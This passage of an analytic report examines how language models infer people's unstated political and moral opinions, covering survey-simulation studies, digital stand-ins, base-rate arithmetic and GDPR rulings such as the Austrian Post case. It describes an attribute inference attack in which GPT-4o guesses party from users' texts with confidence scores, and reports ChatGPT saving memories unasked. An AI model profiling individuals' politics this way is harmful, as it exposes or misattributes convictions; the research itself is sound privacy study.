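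Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, found the same pattern in newer models. They used three American surveys, with 622, 856 and 1,284 respondents, and described each person to the model by age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Party explained between 2.5 and 7.6 times as much of the variation in the models' answers as it did among the real respondents. The most extreme results came from GPT-6.1-Sol, a commercial model tested on one of the surveys in October 2026. The spread of its answers within each party was 41 per cent of the real spread. Answering all the questions at once may have made its answers follow party more closely, but greater capability did not solve the problem in either study.

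A hypothetical example shows how a spread of 41 per cent affects a minority. Suppose a group's answers on a seven-point scale follow a bell curve with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 1.5. About 16 per cent of members fall below 3.5, on the opposing side. If the standard deviation shrinks to 41 per cent of its original value, fewer than 1 per cent fall below 3.5.

The obvious fixes work badly. When Bang and colleagues told models that real people hold mixed views, or gave each simulated person a life story, the answers followed the party line less, but mainly because they became more random. On one model, simulated people who answered the same question twice were only 33 to 59 per cent as consistent as real people. Giving each simulated person fixed departures from the party's position worked better, though the result still differed from a human sample more than two human samples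 differ from each other. Because these departures were chosen at random, a method like this might get the number of dissenters right without showing what any actual dissenter thinks.

The training that makes models behave as developers want may be partly to blame. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) reports that this training makes a model's answers less varied, an effect it calls consensus collapse. The paper also cites a 2025 study by Angelina Wang and colleagues, in which models prompted with demographic identities reduced varied groups to stereotypes.

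There is also evidence that a model can barely respond to group identity, rather than caricature it. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), which used published results from Pew surveys, found that replacing a person's entire demographic description moved a model's answers by less than 2 per cent of the size of its error. Descriptions of race had the least reliable effect. Developers could correct for a model that always exaggerated group differences, but because the findings conflict, they have to check each group's estimate against real answers from that group.

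In all these experiments, the models worked from demographic labels. The assisted-dying developer also has chats and survey answers, which may show how one parish writer differs from another, and Bang and colleagues cite work in which data on individual respondents made simulations more faithful. The results are therefore strong evidence against asking a chatbot what Catholics think, but weaker evidence against the developer's plan.

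### Who could speak for the group

Data-Pop Alliance, a research partnership on big data, points out that a group privacy right protects people only if the group has the legal standing to enforce it in court. The midnight writers have no such standing and do not know that they need it. They could become a group like the parish if they found one another and organised, but somebody would first have to tell them that the model had grouped them together.

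Groups with recognised leaders have a different problem, which is that the leaders may not speak for every member. A bishop could tell the developer that Catholics oppose assisted dying, leaving out the same dissenting 30 per cent of parish writers that a crude model would. Giving the right to the leaders could make matters worse for dissenters, who might prefer a fair estimate to an official spokesman.

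Defenders can reply that the law already protects groups whose members never meet. In an American class action, one plaintiff can sue on behalf of everyone who bought a car with a faulty seat belt, even if the fault is all that connects them. Discrimination law protects people of a given race or sex without requiring them to elect a representative. Mühlhoff would likewise rely on supervisory authorities and class actions. This answers the objection about standing, but in both precedents someone can identify the wrong and the people it harmed. A group defined by hundreds of small features of people's writing is much harder for anyone outside the company to identify.

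### Research that helps the group

If smokers had had a right to stop others from learning things about them, they could have blocked the research on smoking and cancer to keep their insurance premiums down, and the health of people who had not yet started smoking would have suffered. Parish writers might likewise want to block a study of their views on dying that would show hospices how to serve them better. An absolute right against inference would therefore be hard to defend. A more modest right might protect people from inference only as far as it can without unreasonably burdening everyone else, but someone would still have to decide which burdens are unreasonable.

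Mühlhoff proposes limits on purpose rather than a veto. Legislators would list the purposes, such as health research and spam filtering, for which companies may process even anonymous data, and the limits would still apply to a trained model if it were transferred. Consent alone would no longer authorise processing that links one person's data with other people's or helps to build a predictive model.

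Read literally, that last rule would cover ordinary opinion polling. A pollster who asks 2,000 willing people about assisted dying and uses a regression to estimate the views of older Catholics is linking their data and building a predictive model. Legislators could add opinion research to the list of approved purposes, but the developer would say that it was also doing opinion research. Legislators would then have to decide whether estimating a million people's moral views to set a rule for an AI assistant benefits society, which is close to the question everyone else in this debate disagrees about.

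Critics might also worry that the argument would restrict ordinary speech. A Catholic who explains her views in a newspaper helps readers guess what other Catholics think, and it would be alarming if she therefore had a duty to other Catholics to keep quiet. Mühlhoff does want people to recognise that their data can harm others, but the legal duties that Mühlhoff and Viljoen propose fall mainly on the organisations that collect data. Those organisations can infer far more from two thousand answers than any reader can from one article.

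### Privacy, discrimination or misrepresentation

Treating people according to their group's average looks like discrimination, and making false claims about their beliefs looks like misrepresentation. A bad opinion poll could lead to both without predicting any individual's view. Of the harms to the parish writers and the small church, only the exposure of a minority's convictions clearly resembles a loss of privacy. Mühlhoff contrasts theft, which threatens confidential data, with prediction, which threatens fairness and equal treatment. The narrower definition of predictive privacy also depends on the possibility of unequal treatment. The developer's original plan gives every user the same rule, so it would violate predictive privacy under that definition only because someone could later use its predictions to treat people differently.

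Defenders can reasonably answer that discrimination law protects a list of characteristics such as race and religion, and a model's groups may match none of them. For example, an insurer could charge more to dog owners in Wales aged 38 to 40 who exercise regularly, a group that appears on no such list. Victims also usually have to show that somebody treated them worse, which is difficult when they do not know the group exists. Data protection can apply before anyone treats them worse.

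This is a good argument for preventive rules, whatever one calls the harm. The name still matters because it affects the remedy. People who think a group has lost privacy will want companies to know less about it, but if the group is misrepresented, companies may need to know more. When 20 older Catholics stand in for 15 per cent of the country, for example, the best remedy is to survey more older Catholics.

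Mühlhoff's proposed collective rights could serve both aims. Affected groups, or a public body acting for them, could demand to know what a model predicts about them and to have those predictions corrected or deleted. Viljoen would go further and put decisions about collecting and using data under democratic institutions. The consent assemblies described earlier might be one such institution. Both proposals would give parish writers some influence over a model that none of them agreed to.

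However, the right to know what a model predicts about a group can expose that prediction to outsiders. To let the small church check the claim that 95 per cent of its members oppose assisted dying, the developer has to disclose the figure, and if every member sees it, their opponents probably will too. An auditor bound to secrecy could instead compare the figure with answers from members who agreed to talk. The church would then have to trust the auditor, and members who wanted to keep their views from everyone would still be relying on others to speak for them.

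## How accurately undisclosed opinions can be inferred

An auditor would learn little from a single figure for how accurately a developer predicts people's opinions, because accuracy depends on what each person wrote, how common the opinion is, and how well someone could have guessed it without reading anything. Researchers have also tested predictions of political party far more often than predictions of views on moral questions such as assisted dying.

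In 2013 Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel used the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 volunteers to predict private traits, including political affiliation. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model could tell which was which 85 per cent of the time, but they had to train it on thousands of people whose politics they already knew. Language models removed that requirement. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues gave several language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked about traits such as location, income and occupation, but not political views. GPT-4 got about 85 per cent right at the first guess. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) credits this work as the first on inferring personal traits this way with large language models.

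### How the attack works

An attacker carries out an attribute inference attack with a language model by collecting one person's texts, asking the model for a guess about each, and combining the guesses. In the tests for *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, the researchers told the model to answer "Republican" or "Democratic" and rate its confidence from 1 to 5. They gave GPT-4o, the stronger of their two models, no examples to learn from.

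They tried three ways of combining the guesses. Suppose a user has written five texts. The model guesses Democratic for three of them, with confidence 2, 2 and 1, and Republican for the other two, with confidence 5 and 4. A simple majority vote classifies the user as a Democrat. Weighting each guess by its confidence classifies the user as a Republican, by 9 points to 5. The third method keeps only the guesses with the highest confidence, here the single 5, and also classifies the user as a Republican.

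### Guessing party from other subjects

The researchers tested the attack on 3,511 users of the debating website Debate.org who had stated their party and 1,992 Reddit users whom the researchers sorted by party themselves. Both groups were split almost evenly between Republicans and Democrats. The researchers separated texts about politics from texts on 22 other subjects, such as religion, science and music.

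They scored the guesses with a measure called F1. For each party, it combines precision (the share of people the model assigned to the party who really belong to it) with recall (the share of the party's real supporters whom the model found):

$F_1 = \dfrac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$

The final score is the average of the F1 scores for the two parties. Suppose a model judges 100 Republicans and 100 Democrats, and calls 90 people Republican, 65 of them correctly. Its precision for Republicans is 72 per cent and its recall is 65 per cent, which gives an F1 of 0.684. The F1 for Democrats is 0.714, so the average is 0.699. The model classified 140 of the 200 people correctly, or 70 per cent. When the two groups are the same size, the average F1 is usually close to the share of correct guesses, and random guessing scores about 0.5.

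GPT-4o scored as follows.

| What GPT-4o had to go on | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One non-political text | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's non-political texts, weighted by confidence | 0.682 | 0.772 |
| Only the non-political texts it was most confident about | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| The same, after stricter removal of political content | 0.670 | 0.722 |
| Only the political texts it was most confident about | 0.750 | 0.829 |

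From non-political text, then, GPT-4o got nearly seven in ten Debate.org users right and about four in five Reddit users.

Accuracy varied widely with confidence because most texts revealed very little. Guesses with the lowest confidence were about as good as a coin toss, while those with the highest scored above 0.8. On Reddit, the most successful method used only about 2.4 of each user's 21 texts. Someone can write about football for months without revealing their politics, then reveal them in one comment about electric cars. An attacker who has more of a person's posts is more likely to find such a comment. To compare GPT-4o with older methods, the researchers also scored it on a fifth of the data at a time. Its user-level scores on non-political text then fell to 0.649 and 0.689, probably because it had fewer texts per person.

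The best of the older methods scored 0.599 and 0.619 in that comparison, even after training on users whose party was known. One of these methods did about as well as GPT-4o on single Debate.org texts. The language model's main advantage may be that anyone can use it without collecting training data.

### Who was in the test

The researchers assumed which party Reddit users supported, without asking them, based on two partisan forums, r/Conservative and r/democrats. They chose people whose comments in one of the forums had received more upvotes than downvotes on average, and labelled them as supporters of the matching party. They then left out everything those users had written in the two forums. To check the labels, five of the researchers read 50 upvoted comments and guessed each writer's party. Their individual guesses matched the forum 85 per cent of the time, and their majority guess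 matched it 92 per cent of the time. This shows that the comments looked partisan to readers, but doesn't establish how the writers vote.

Both groups also consist of people who are open about their politics. The test included no independents, and the model had to choose between two parties. A woman who has told nobody what she thinks about assisted dying probably writes differently from someone who gets upvotes in r/Conservative, so the model would probably be less accurate for people like her.

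Some of the "non-political" text was close to politics, too. GPT-4o did nearly as well on Debate.org arguments about religion (0.742) as on those about politics. The health debates included arguments about abortion, and the economics debates included some about the minimum wage. Someone who argues about abortion on a debating site has more or less stated a political opinion. For the Reddit data, GPT-4o sorted forums by their descriptions, and it put r/climateskeptics under science and r/MarchAgainstNazis under society.

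The stricter filter removed any text that a separate classifier judged to be political, and the Reddit score fell from 0.799 to 0.722. Part of the original result therefore probably came from political remarks in unexpected places. Some political remarks may have remained, because the classifier was not very good at recognising political text on Reddit. Sport, music, fashion and films gave weaker results than religion or science, although words such as "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" still raised the model's confidence.

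Opinions are much easier to identify when people state them. *Demographic Divides in Political Content Exposure on Facebook* (2026) reports that a Llama model correctly distinguished left-leaning from right-leaning statements 98 per cent of the time in one collection and 84.5 per cent in another.

These results support critics who say that people cannot keep their politics private simply by avoiding the subject. They offer less support for Munch's comparison with X-raying a locked safe, because the guesses are much less reliable than an X-ray. They are wrong for one person in five, even among people chosen for being openly partisan.

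### Guessing party from advertisements

In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could guess someone's political party without reading anything the person had written. They used more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australian volunteers, who had installed a browser plugin that recorded the advertisements and filled in a questionnaire about themselves. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash described each advertisement, guessed what the person behind each browsing session was like, and combined its notes from all the sessions.

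The model chose each user's party preference from five options: Labor, the Liberal–National Coalition, the Greens, another party or none. It was right for 41.6 per cent of users. Drawing a party at random in line with national figures would have been right about 20 per cent of the time.

But the volunteers were not politically representative of Australia. Thirty-seven per cent preferred Labor, 35 per cent the Greens and only 3 per cent the Coalition. Somebody who knew this could have scored 37 per cent by answering "Labor" every time, without looking at the advertisements. A stranger might not know it, so the comparison with national figures is a reasonable way to judge a stranger's attack. Always answering "Labor" is the better baseline for measuring how much the advertisements reveal about party preference, and against it the model's gain is closer to four points than to twenty. The model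 did, however, identify some supporters of other parties, which a constant guess never would.

UNSW's *Think online ads are harmless?* (2026), the university's announcement of the study, describes the results as having "surprising accuracy". That may be fair for gender, which the model predicted correctly 76 per cent of the time, but hardly for political party. In the same announcement, lead author Baiyu Chen explains that advertisements carry information about users because platforms choose them partly from profiles they have already inferred. Anyone who infers traits from the advertisements is therefore relying partly on Facebook's own guesses, some of which are wrong.

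However, the researchers estimate that the model cost 223 times less than human judges. An ordinary browser extension, such as a coupon finder, could carry out the attack by collecting the advertisements without the user noticing. A campaign choosing whom to canvass might find even poor guesses about millions of people worth the cost.

### Whether newer models guess better

The Debate.org and Reddit test used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which date from 2024, and nobody appears to have published a repeat with current models. The indirect evidence is mixed. *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) reports that two stronger models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K3, recovered more personal attributes than weaker models did from the same conversation records. But the stronger models also reasoned before answering, and the experiment did not separate the effect of reasoning from the effect of model strength.

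Chen and colleagues compared six models on 100 of the Australian browsing sessions. GPT-5 guessed gender correctly in 76 per cent of them and GPT-4o in 60 per cent. GPT-5 guessed political party correctly in 25 per cent and GPT-4o in 26 per cent, while human judges averaged 25 per cent. A hundred sessions are too few to rank the models, but a handful of advertisements may not contain enough information about someone's politics for even a better model to infer their party.

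Two years of chats contain much more information. The assisted-dying developer could also train its model on survey answers to the exact question, instead of relying on general knowledge about partisans. Such a system might score higher than GPT-4o did, but no one has yet tested whether it would do much better.

### What chatbots keep about their users

A chatbot's maker may already hold a profile of a user, whereas an attacker has to gather the person's texts and question a model about them. ChatGPT saves short notes called memories about a user and draws on them in later conversations. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States. They had requested their data under the GDPR and donated it.

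ChatGPT had saved 96 per cent of the notes without an explicit request from the user. OpenAI's stated policy is that ChatGPT should not store sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues sorted the notes using GPT-4o, which classified 7 per cent as containing special category data, most often about health. That figure is rough, because GPT-4o's labels for the legal categories matched those of human checkers only 74 per cent of the time. GPT-4o also classified 52 per cent of the notes as containing something about the user's inner life. Most of these recorded a desire or goal, and 11 per cent recorded a belief.

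Most of the notes repeated what users had said. GPT-4o, acting as judge, rated 77 per cent of them as directly stated or paraphrased and 14 per cent as logical inferences. It found weak support for 5 per cent and none for 4 per cent, although some of these may have come from uploaded files that it did not have access to.

When one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT saved the note "User likes Nirvana", though the user may have been making a playlist for somebody else. A mistake like this matters little by itself, but a model that later guessed the user's politics from their musical taste would treat the note as a fact and base a second inference on it. A user who opened the memory settings would see the note but not the guess about their politics.

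Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, studied how ChatGPT uses a person's political opinions when answering questions on other subjects. They invented a user with typical Republican views, one with typical Democratic views, and a neutral one with no stated views. They told ChatGPT the first two users' opinions on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination without naming a party, then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers for the Republican user mentioned "economy" and "local" more often, and those for the Democratic user mentioned "democracy" and "global" more often.

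The invented users had made their party obvious, so the experiment doesn't measure how well ChatGPT guesses a hidden view. It was also small, and ChatGPT's answers vary between attempts. But the experiment suggests that a system can let a user's opinion about abortion affect its answers on other subjects. If ChatGPT misread a real user, that person would get answers slanted towards somebody else's politics and might never notice.

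A system can also expose information that it never puts into words. When several computers share the work of running a language model, they pass one another long lists of numbers, known as hidden states, instead of the user's text. Lyu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Risks of Intermediate Representations*, recovered sensitive attributes from these numbers alone, with accuracy of up to 99.7 per cent on one data set. This does not mean that anyone can guess an undisclosed political opinion that accurately, but it does mean that a developer cannot assume that withholding the text of a chat hides what the chat reveals.

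### Party and moral views

Researchers favour party affiliation because it is easy to check, but it can be a poor guide to a moral view. Suppose, with invented figures, that users are split equally between Democrats and Republicans, and that 70 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans want an assistant to explain the legal options for assisted dying to anyone who raises the subject. A developer that guesses "yes" for everyone is right 60 per cent of the time. Knowing every user's party would not improve that figure, because "yes" is still the best guess for Democrats and either guess is right for half of the Republicans.

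*Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) describes a test of whether language models can predict people's policy choices better than their political side alone does. Brazilian participants chose between pairs of policies from the programmes of Lula and Bolsonaro, the main candidates in the 2022 presidential election. The researchers trained language models on some of these choices and compared their predictions with the rule that people always prefer the policy of the candidate on their own side. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. When left-wing participants had chosen one of Lula's policies, every model predicted this at least 80 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for the rule. The models could also predict choices between two policies from the same candidate, which the rule cannot do.

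This supports the case for prediction, because it shows that a model can infer more about a person than their party affiliation reveals. But unlike the million users in the assisted-dying example, the participants had answered questions of the same kind.

Most of the evidence on moral views concerns populations. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026), a review of research on digital stand-ins, cites one study that compared GPT's estimates of moral attitudes with national survey averages, and another that found that models captured the world's moral diversity poorly and stereotyped cultures in predictable ways. A model could match a national average and still be wrong about most of the country's people. There seems to be no published study in which a model predicted individuals' unstated moral views from their ordinary chats and researchers then checked the predictions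 with each person. Such a study would be the most useful evidence for judging the assisted-dying plan.

### How closely digital stand-ins match people

The closest tests of this use digital stand-ins, which are models built to answer as particular people would. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built one for each of a large group of Americans from that person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and other topics. They ran 19 new studies in which people and their stand-ins answered the same questions, and compared 164 results.

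They measured accuracy by how far the stand-in's answer was from the person's, as a share of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a seven-point scale and the stand-in answers 6, the accuracy is 83 per cent. They also measured correlation, which shows whether people who gave higher answers had stand-ins that gave higher answers. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relationship.

| What the answers were based on | Accuracy | Correlation |
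|---|---|---|
| Random choice, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| A model told nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| A model given 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| A model given more than 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The model's accuracy of 75 per cent is only slightly better than the 73 per cent scored by a model told nothing about the person. A model can score well by predicting a middling answer for everyone. If half of a group answer 3 and half answer 5, a model that always predicts 4 has an accuracy of 83 per cent but cannot tell any two people apart. The 500 answers helped the model rank people only slightly, and the correlation was even lower on political questions.

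The stand-ins also varied less than the people on 154 of the 164 results. They were more accurate for political moderates and for people with higher incomes and more education. A developer that relied on them would serve people with strong convictions worst, and those people may care most about how an assistant discusses dying. Peng and colleagues tried several other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and none did better overall.

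Later work has had more success. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) simulated 500 people from a long-running German household survey, using up to 766 facts and answers per person. Their best accuracy was 78.8 per cent, and their best correlation, from a different model, was 0.590. One of their models scored about 65 per cent with no information about the person, 71 per cent with basic demographic facts and 76 per cent with all the facts and answers.

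However, only 7 of the 183 test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, while most concerned subjects such as jobs, housing, income and migration. Facts about a person's job and household tend to go together, so the result gives little reason to expect a correlation of 0.590 for opinions on assisted dying.

Kinzinger and Hartmann also describe an earlier project in which Park and colleagues built stand-ins for 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Because people do not always repeat their own answers two weeks later, Park and colleagues scored the stand-ins relative to each person's own consistency, counted as 1. The stand-ins scored 0.83 on a general social survey, and models given only demographic facts scored 0.74. This is the most encouraging result for individual prediction. But as Peng and colleagues point out, the data are not public, so others cannot check how much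 the interviews had already covered the test questions. The method also requires a two-hour interview, which demands more of a person than asking for their opinion directly.

Defenders of prediction might reply that a developer only needs its stand-ins to be right on average. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) separates the two standards and explains that matching individuals still matters, because it limits how many human answers the predictions can replace. A standard statistical result shows how much. If a developer has *n* answers from a random sample, and predictions with correlation *r* for an unlimited number of other people, the best it can do is to match the precision of a survey with

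$n_{\text{effective}} = \dfrac{n}{1 - r^2}$

answers. With 1,000 answers and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to 1,042. Predicting the opinions of a million people would then be worth about as much as surveying 42 more. With a correlation of 0.59, it would be worth about 530 more, which might be a real saving. The formula assumes that the people who answered are a random sample, so it leaves out any help that predictions might give in correcting for non-response.

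### Opinions that few people hold

All these tests concern opinions or parties that many people support. Guesses that someone holds a rare opinion are much less reliable, even when the method is equally good.

A developer could truthfully advertise a model as 90 per cent accurate even if most of the people it flags as holding a rare opinion don't hold it. Suppose that 1 per cent of a million users think doctors should be free to end the life of any adult who asks, healthy or not. A model flags 90 per cent of the users who hold this view and wrongly flags 10 per cent of those who don't. It therefore flags 9,000 of the 10,000 who hold the view and 99,000 of the 990,000 who don't. Only about 8 per cent of the 108,000 flagged users hold the view.

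If half of the million people held the view, 90 per cent of those flagged by the same model would hold it. The Debate.org and Reddit samples were split almost evenly, so the scores on them are weak evidence of how well a model would find members of a small movement. If only 1 per cent of the million held the view, even a model that was right 99 per cent of the time for both groups would flag 9,900 people who held it and 9,900 who did not.

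The errors matter less for totals. Counting flags would suggest that 10.8 per cent of users hold the view, more than ten times the true share. But a developer that knows how often the model errs can correct the total:

$\text{true share} = \dfrac{\text{flagged share} - \text{false alarm rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false alarm rate}} = \dfrac{0.108 - 0.10}{0.90 - 0.10} = 0.01$

This supports the defenders' claim that a method can be wrong about many individuals and right about the public. But the correction is sensitive to small errors in the assumed false alarm rate. If the real rate is 11 per cent and the developer believes it is 10, the estimate more than doubles, to about 2.2 per cent. If the real rate is 9 per cent, the estimate falls below zero. For rare opinions, the developer would need to measure the error rate very precisely by asking a large number of people, and it could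 then use their answers instead of inferring opinions. For an opinion that half the public holds, the same one-point mistake would shift the estimate by less than a point.

### Who is harmed by right and wrong guesses

The list of 108,000 names may expose the 9,000 people who hold the view, and the other 99,000 may be held to account for a view they never held. Which group is harmed more depends on how someone uses the list.

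An employer that quietly turned away everyone on the list would mostly hurt people with ordinary opinions. If they found out, they could protest that the guess was wrong, but so could the 9,000 people the model had flagged correctly, and the employer couldn't tell the two groups apart. The model's mistakes give those 9,000 some protection, but much less against someone who can investigate further. A security service that could read the chats of everyone on the list would have cut its search from a million people to 108,000 and kept nine-tenths of those it was looking for. An inaccurate model can therefore still help expose people's real opinions, which weakens the common reassurance that a bad model threatens nobody's privacy.

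Critics of inference who stress how well models can guess strengthen the complaint about exposed secrets, but also the case for using predictions to represent people. If they stress the errors instead, they weaken that case, but then most of the victims are people whose secrets remain safe. Defenders can reply that stand-ins threaten few secrets because, on present evidence, they barely beat demographic facts, but such stand-ins also add little to a well-weighted survey. People who hold that learning from statistics violates nobody's privacy can point out that much of the apparent success, for instance in the Australian study, comes from knowing what is common in a group, as one would expect from the comparison with imputation. Those who worry about groups can point to the stand-ins' narrow range of answers.

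A developer can trade one kind of harm for the other by changing the confidence level at which the model flags someone. With a stricter cut-off, the model might find only half of the 10,000 but wrongly flag just 1 per cent of the others. The list would shrink to 14,900 names, and 89,100 fewer people would be wrongly listed. But about a third of the people listed would hold the view, instead of a twelfth, so anyone who obtained the list would have much better reason to believe it.

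## Whether a guessed opinion is sensitive data under the GDPR

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing personal data "revealing" political opinions or religious or philosophical beliefs, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. A party's membership list clearly reveals political opinions, but a company's computed probability that someone holds an opinion is harder to classify, because the person never expressed the opinion and may not hold it. When an opinion is rare, a model may be wrong about most of the people it flags.

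Article 9 applies only if the guess is personal data and reveals one of the traits that the article lists. The GDPR does not cover a guess that is not personal data. If the guess is personal data but reveals no listed trait, the GDPR's ordinary rules apply, which give a company more ways to justify using it.

### Sexual orientation deduced from a partner's name

In August 2022, the EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on data that can reveal sensitive information indirectly, in the Lithuanian case *OT* (C-184/20). Lithuania required the heads of publicly funded organisations to declare their private interests, including those of a spouse or partner, and an ethics commission published most of each declaration online. The case began when the authorities penalised someone for not filing a declaration, according to Inside Privacy's *Special category data by inference*. The Lithuanian court asked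 whether publishing details that could indirectly disclose political opinions, trade union membership or sexual orientation counts as processing special category data.

The CJEU held that Article 9 covers publishing data that indirectly reveals someone's sexual orientation, even if the data is not sensitive in itself. A partner's name can be such data, since a reader who learns that a man lives with a partner named Jonas can infer the sexual orientation of both men.

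The court based its reasoning partly on the wording of Article 9, which bans processing data "revealing" political opinions and beliefs, but data "concerning" health, sex life or sexual orientation. The judges accepted that "revealing" fits facts that a reader works out by deduction or cross-referencing, while "concerning" seems to require a more direct link. They still gave sexual orientation the same protection, because the GDPR elsewhere defines health data as data that "reveal" someone's health, and because a narrow reading would defeat the aim of strongly protecting sensitive information.

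The court's reasoning covers political opinions more easily than sexual orientation, because the GDPR refers to data "revealing" political opinions, and that word already fits deduction. However, the court's formal answer mentions only sexual orientation.

*OT* does not settle whether a guess that is only probably right counts as sensitive data. A partner's name reveals sexual orientation with near certainty, without any statistics. The judgment also concerned facts from which a reader *could* infer something sensitive, whereas a developer that predicts opinions has already made the inference.

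### Party websites and hay fever tablets

Germany's competition authority ordered Meta to stop combining people's activity on other websites and apps with their Facebook accounts unless they consented. Those websites could include political parties' pages and gay dating services. In *Meta Platforms* (C-252/21), decided in July 2023, the CJEU held that Article 9 applies if such processing can reveal sensitive information about the user or anyone else. It left the German court to check whether Meta's processing could.

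Two other parts of the judgment matter more for guessed opinions. The ban applies even if the information is wrong, and even if the company wasn't trying to obtain sensitive information. It also covers a whole batch of data if any item in it is sensitive and the company cannot separate the items when it collects them.

The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024) in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23) came closer to the question of probability. A German pharmacist sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines through Amazon. A competitor sued, arguing that the pharmacist was handling health data without customers' consent. According to HÄRTING's *The handling of sensitive data in online shops*, the data consisted of the customer's name, the delivery address and the details needed to identify the medicine.

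Someone who orders hay fever tablets may be buying them for a daughter. Advocate General Szpunar, the court's adviser on the case, had recommended treating such orders as ordinary data because they support only hypothetical or imprecise conclusions. The judges disagreed and considered it enough that the medicine was probably for the customer. They repeated that neither accuracy nor intention matters. Mason Hayes & Curran's *Prescription Medicines and the GDPR* notes that the judges also saw no reason to treat prescription and non-prescription medicines differently.

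The court considered false information again in December 2025, in *Russmedia* (C-492/23). A stranger had posted an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. The court treated the advertisement as data about her sex life even though it was untrue.

These rulings reject the defence that a guess is only probable, or wrong. But the Facebook user had visited a website and the pharmacist's customer had ordered a medicine, so the data recorded something each person did. The rulings leave open cases where a company guesses someone's politics from other people's answers, which Austrian courts have dealt with.

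### How Austrian Post estimated people's politics

Österreichische Post, the Austrian postal company, also sold addresses to advertisers. The VwGH (2021), Austria's highest administrative court, described how the company produced what it called party affinities. From 2017, polling firms asked anonymous respondents about their interest in election advertising, and about their age, education, income and place of residence. The company used these characteristics to define marketing groups, then combined the polls with regional election results to calculate how likely the members of each group were to want advertising from each of five parties.

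Up to this point, the method resembles the group estimates that survey statisticians make when they correct a poll. But the company then assigned each person to a group and recorded that group's results with the person's name, address and date of birth. Everyone received a rating of "very low", "low", "high" or "very high" for each party. Two neighbours of the same age, schooling and income would tend to get the same ratings, even if they disagreed about politics. The company did not ask people for consent, and it sold the data to political parties.

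Press reports led the Austrian data protection authority to open an investigation in January 2019. The dispute then split into three cases: an order to stop the processing, a lawsuit by one man, and a fine.

| Date | Decision-maker | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 | Data protection authority | Banned the processing and ordered the company to delete the data |
| October 2019 | Data protection authority | Fined the company €18 million |
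| November 2020 | Federal Administrative Court | Upheld the ban but cancelled the fine |
| April 2021 | Supreme Court | Upheld an injunction for one man and asked the CJEU about damages |
| December 2021 | VwGH | Upheld the ban |
| May 2023 | CJEU | Explained when people can claim damages |
| December 2024 | Federal Administrative Court | Reinstated the fine at €16 million |
| June 2026 | VwGH | Reduced the fine to €13 million |

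The authority originally found that the company had processed political opinions by statistically attributing party preferences to people, as summarised in the EDPB's *Austrian Data Protection Authority finalises investigation into Österreichische Post AG* (2019). Every court that ruled on this point agreed.

### Why the estimates were personal data

The company argued that an affinity described an anonymous marketing group and was at most a guess about any one member. It said that if such a figure were personal data, nobody could publish election results, because readers can also use those to guess how their neighbours voted.

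The VwGH answered that an election analysis does not describe how any particular person voted, whereas the company had deliberately attached its figures to named individuals. The judges relied on *Nowak* (2017), in which the CJEU held that personal data include opinions and assessments about someone as well as facts. A note that "X is a reliable employee" is therefore information about X, whether or not X is reliable, and so is a statement that X probably wants advertising from the Greens.

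The Federal Administrative Court had reached this result using criteria that the Article 29 Working Party set out in 2007. According to BDK Advokati's *Austria*, the court found that the content of the affinities concerned specific people. Their purpose was to treat those people in a particular way, so that parties could avoid the cost of writing to people who weren't interested. They also affected people, since some received a party's advertising and others did not.

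The VwGH was asking whether a company had put a claim about someone in that person's file, and the company plainly had. Bun and colleagues, who defended the US census, might say that these ratings were not about the person either, since they too could change when someone moved house. But their question was whether anyone's confidential answers had leaked, and the survey respondents in Austria could not complain of that.

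### Why the estimates revealed political opinions

The company's better argument concerned the word "revealing" in Article 9. The German text refers to data from which political opinions *hervorgehen*, or emerge. The lawyer Rainer Knyrim had argued in print that an opinion can emerge only from something that comes from the person. Nothing in the company's files came from the people it rated. It had rated the claimant using strangers' answers, and he had not visited a website or signed a petition.

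The Supreme Court rejected this in April 2021, in a passage that the VwGH quoted at length and adopted. Its reasoning ran roughly as follows:

1. Article 9 exists partly because some information exposes people to especially serious discrimination.
2. People can suffer that discrimination because of a political view that others merely assume they hold.
3. Article 9 must therefore cover assumed political preferences as well as real ones.
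4. The view that the company assumed the claimant held was obvious from its file, so the file revealed it.

The argument depends on reading Article 9 to protect opinions attributed to a person as well as opinions the person actually holds. An estimate from strangers' answers reveals very little about the person's actual opinion, but a file that states the attributed opinion reveals that opinion completely. A critic could object that nobody can reveal an opinion that does not exist. This objection was serious in 2021 but has become much weaker since the CJEU held that Article 9 applies to incorrect information.

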